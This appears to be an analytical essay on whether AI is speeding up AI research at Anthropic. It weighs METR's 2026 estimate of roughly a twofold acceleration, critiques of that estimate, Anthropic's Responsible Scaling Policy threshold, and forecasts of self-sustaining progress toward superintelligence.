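Anthropic has published several such figures. Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code by May 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that the typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

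In September, the company reported an estimate that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. This is more relevant to self-improvement, but it doesn't show how much Claude sped up the work or whether Claude was leading the most important parts.

Lines of code are a poor measure of productivity. AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job, and people may ask it for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. Coding is also only part of research. If AI cuts the time to code an experiment from a day to ten minutes, the researcher may still have to wait a week for the result. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

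Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), estimated what the eightfold increase would imply. One of his formulas is

productivity gain = M^β

where *M* is how many times as much code people produce and β is the share of their time they spent coding before AI. If *M* is 8 and β is 50%, researchers become about 2.8 times as productive. The other standard formulas he tried also gave more than 2. But he assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If half the new lines were padding, *M* would be only 4 and the gain would fall to 2.

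Making researchers more productive speeds up AI progress, but by less than the gain in productivity. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that if engineers work 1.6 times as fast, AI progress becomes only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The effect is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, research also needs computing power for experiments, and better algorithms account for only about 60–80% of progress.

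Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would make AI as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. Redwood Research thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

METR (2026) also criticised how Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR said that the survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It added that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it.

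Counting discoveries avoids some of these problems because it measures results. Researchers could produce eight times as much code without making discoveries any faster. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped them up. But a simple count gives trivial and major discoveries equal weight, and it can rise just because people search more. Public records are also least complete for the algorithms that matter most here, because AI companies keep their best ones secret.

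### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Because of that secrecy, METR needed a company's internal data. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of the acceleration came from AI. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. The team saw scores for unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it didn't ask to try those models and didn't get to.

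For the main published measurement, METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It included unreleased models, dating them by when most employees could use them. It found that scores rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen about 29 points a year since. At the earlier pace, the past year's gains would have taken nearly two years.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
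|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from uncertainty about how hard the test questions are. An improvement from 80% to 90% is a large gain if the remaining questions are extremely hard, but a small one if they are only slightly harder than the rest. METR found that most of the assumptions it tried about difficulty fit the data about equally well.

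The estimate of 1.4 has two possible explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later gains look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do, in which case comparing the models would hide some of its progress.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. It called this guess very uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was and 80% of the increase comes from AI, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. With the estimate of 1.4, the figure is about 1.3.

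Anthropic's staff didn't agree about the cause either. Brinsa describes one researcher who said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. At this stage AI was mainly helping people do research. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

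*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. This bears on the argument that a shortage of chips will soon slow progress, but outsiders can't check the finding because Anthropic removed the details about bottlenecks from the published version.

It also removed estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for future models and several other measurements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

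METR disclosed that a member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. The published scores are reasonable evidence that Anthropic's progress has accelerated. The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration relies much more on trusting METR's judgement.

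Even so, METR's finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz points out that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

Anthropic may have been late to adopt a method that had already helped OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Agents were then too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's scores also began rising faster, by a similar amount, in late 2025, so the same kind of training might explain both.

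This fits METR's view that other factors mattered at first. It fits less well with METR's guess that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, but readers can't see the evidence for that guess.

One unusually large model may also make the trend look steeper. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data fitted quite well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the first Mythos model, found an acceleration of either 1.86 or 4.28 times, depending on where it placed the change in trend. A few models can therefore greatly affect the result. But later unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

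Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later became more doubtful. The main objection in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experimental compute would by itself make AI progress 1.24 times as fast. The effect of more experimental compute is hard to separate from AI's own contribution, though, because AI may be what makes the extra experiments worth running.

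Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers many times more productive. If it had made each of them seven times as fast, the same model implies that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. This is because, in the model, adding researchers speeds up progress much less than making each one faster, so a sevenfold gain in speed is worth as much as having about fifty times as many researchers.

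OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would have given up about 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to working only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up AI progress as a whole by 10–12%. The survey is a good reason to distrust the largest claims about productivity, but it doesn't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, because it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave and was done at a different company.

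Google DeepMind's recent progress may also be evidence against a large speedup from AI. Tadepalli argues that it caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic in public models even though its internal AI was probably weaker. If having the best internal AI were decisive, the leaders should have pulled further ahead. But Google's enormous supply of chips could explain part of its recovery.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

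The dispute has practical consequences because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its own models, includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the two conditions in the July 2026 version:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research.
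2. The cause is plausibly AI's automation of research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, but that the company also called a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

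By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the published version.

The answer depends partly on how we read the conditions. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period was unusually slow for Anthropic, progress could now be twice as fast as it was then but less than twice the company's best earlier rate. It is also unclear whether AI alone has to double the pace. By METR's central figures, AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and other factors account for the rest of the speedup. On the other hand, the conditions require only that Anthropic expect a doubling, and METR saw nothing likely to stop progress from accelerating further.

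The published evidence can't show whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold. But such a threshold is meant to make a company prepare for faster progress, and a company at 1.97 needs to prepare just as much as one at 2.

### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence

Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress means AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than two. She reasons as follows:

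1. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Better algorithms come from both research labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments stays on trend, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
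3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten times.

This means each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Staff may have been thinking of when they were most productive, and the 2025 trial showed how wrong such impressions can be.

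Cotra then asks what happens if the acceleration compounds. Better AI would speed up researchers further, so they would produce the next improvement sooner. She concludes that a "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

So short a time would be possible if every two years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, doubled the speed of research. Anthropic made its last two years' worth in about one year. It would then make the next two years' worth in six months, the next in three months and the next in six weeks. Even an endless series of such rounds would take only one more year.

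That result depends on every round doubling the speed again. If ideas got harder to find faster than AI improved, or if experiments couldn't go any faster, the rounds would stop getting shorter. The published scores don't show compounding so far. METR's main analysis fits one straight line to the scores before October 2025 and a steeper one to those afterwards, whereas compounding would make the line bend upwards. Nobody has clearly observed the bend that the extrapolation assumes, though a year of scores from a handful of models is too little to rule it out.

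It also assumes that progress on tests will carry over to everything a superintelligence has to do. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks that a computer can usually grade. Tadepalli points out that AI could become superhuman at AI research and still lack the data it needs to master other fields. METR's assessment has no evidence on the step from AI research to other fields, where many people who expect slower progress think AI will get stuck.

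The AI Futures Project found METR's estimate persuasive. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI is speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the project's forecasters, gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

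According to Tadepalli, they also give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually every cognitive task by the end of 2027. One such system might not count as an ASI under a demanding definition, but a company that could run many fast copies of it might soon have an ASI. The forecast changed by more than a year largely because of one assessment of one company, so it could change back almost as quickly if the acceleration fades.

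### Faster progress and self-sustaining acceleration

A doubling of speed doesn't show that AI progress will keep speeding up. Suppose that two companies each double the efficiency of their algorithms once a year. Both then hand all their research to AI, and the next doubling takes six months. Neither gets any more chips. The only difference is in the returns to research, *r*, which are 1.25 at the first company and 0.8 at the second. (As in the earlier comparison of these values, λ is 1.)

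| | Company with r = 1.25 | Company with r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 5.2 months | 7.1 months |
| Third | 4.5 months | 8.5 months |
| Fourth | 4.0 months | 10.1 months |
| Fifth | 3.4 months | 12 months |

The first company keeps accelerating, while the second is back to the pace it had before AI took over by its fifth doubling. But in the first year the two are hard to tell apart, because the first completes about 2.2 doublings and the second about 1.8. Someone who measured their progress then would report that AI had made the first company 2.2 times as fast and the second 1.8 times. METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes both figures.

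Anthropic's staff and supply of chips are still growing. That growth could hold the pace of AI progress at twice its earlier level even if *r* were below 1. The growth also makes it harder to tell whether progress could keep accelerating without more people and chips.

Several measurements would help to settle the question:

- **The pace of algorithmic progress over several generations of models, after subtracting the effects of more staff, chips and data.** If the remaining pace kept rising, that would be the most direct evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. One step up followed by a steady pace would not be.
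- **The effect of better AI on research results.** A company could give randomly chosen teams its newest model and the others the previous one, then compare how much each group improved its algorithms. This would test whether the gain has risen from Cunningham and colleagues' rough average of 9% per index point to the 15% they think the loop needs.
- **The returns to extra AI labour.** If a team had twice as many AI researchers but the same chips, would it find many more improvements or only a few?
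- **The length of each round.** The time between one model starting work on research and a clearly better one replacing it should keep getting shorter if the loop is speeding up.
- **Progress on work that is hard to grade.** Choosing a research direction is a good example. If AI gets better only at well-specified tasks, people will still have to do the rest, and the loop may slow down when it reaches those tasks.

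Anthropic could make most of these measurements now. It removed estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's assessment, and those estimates may already provide part of the first measurement.
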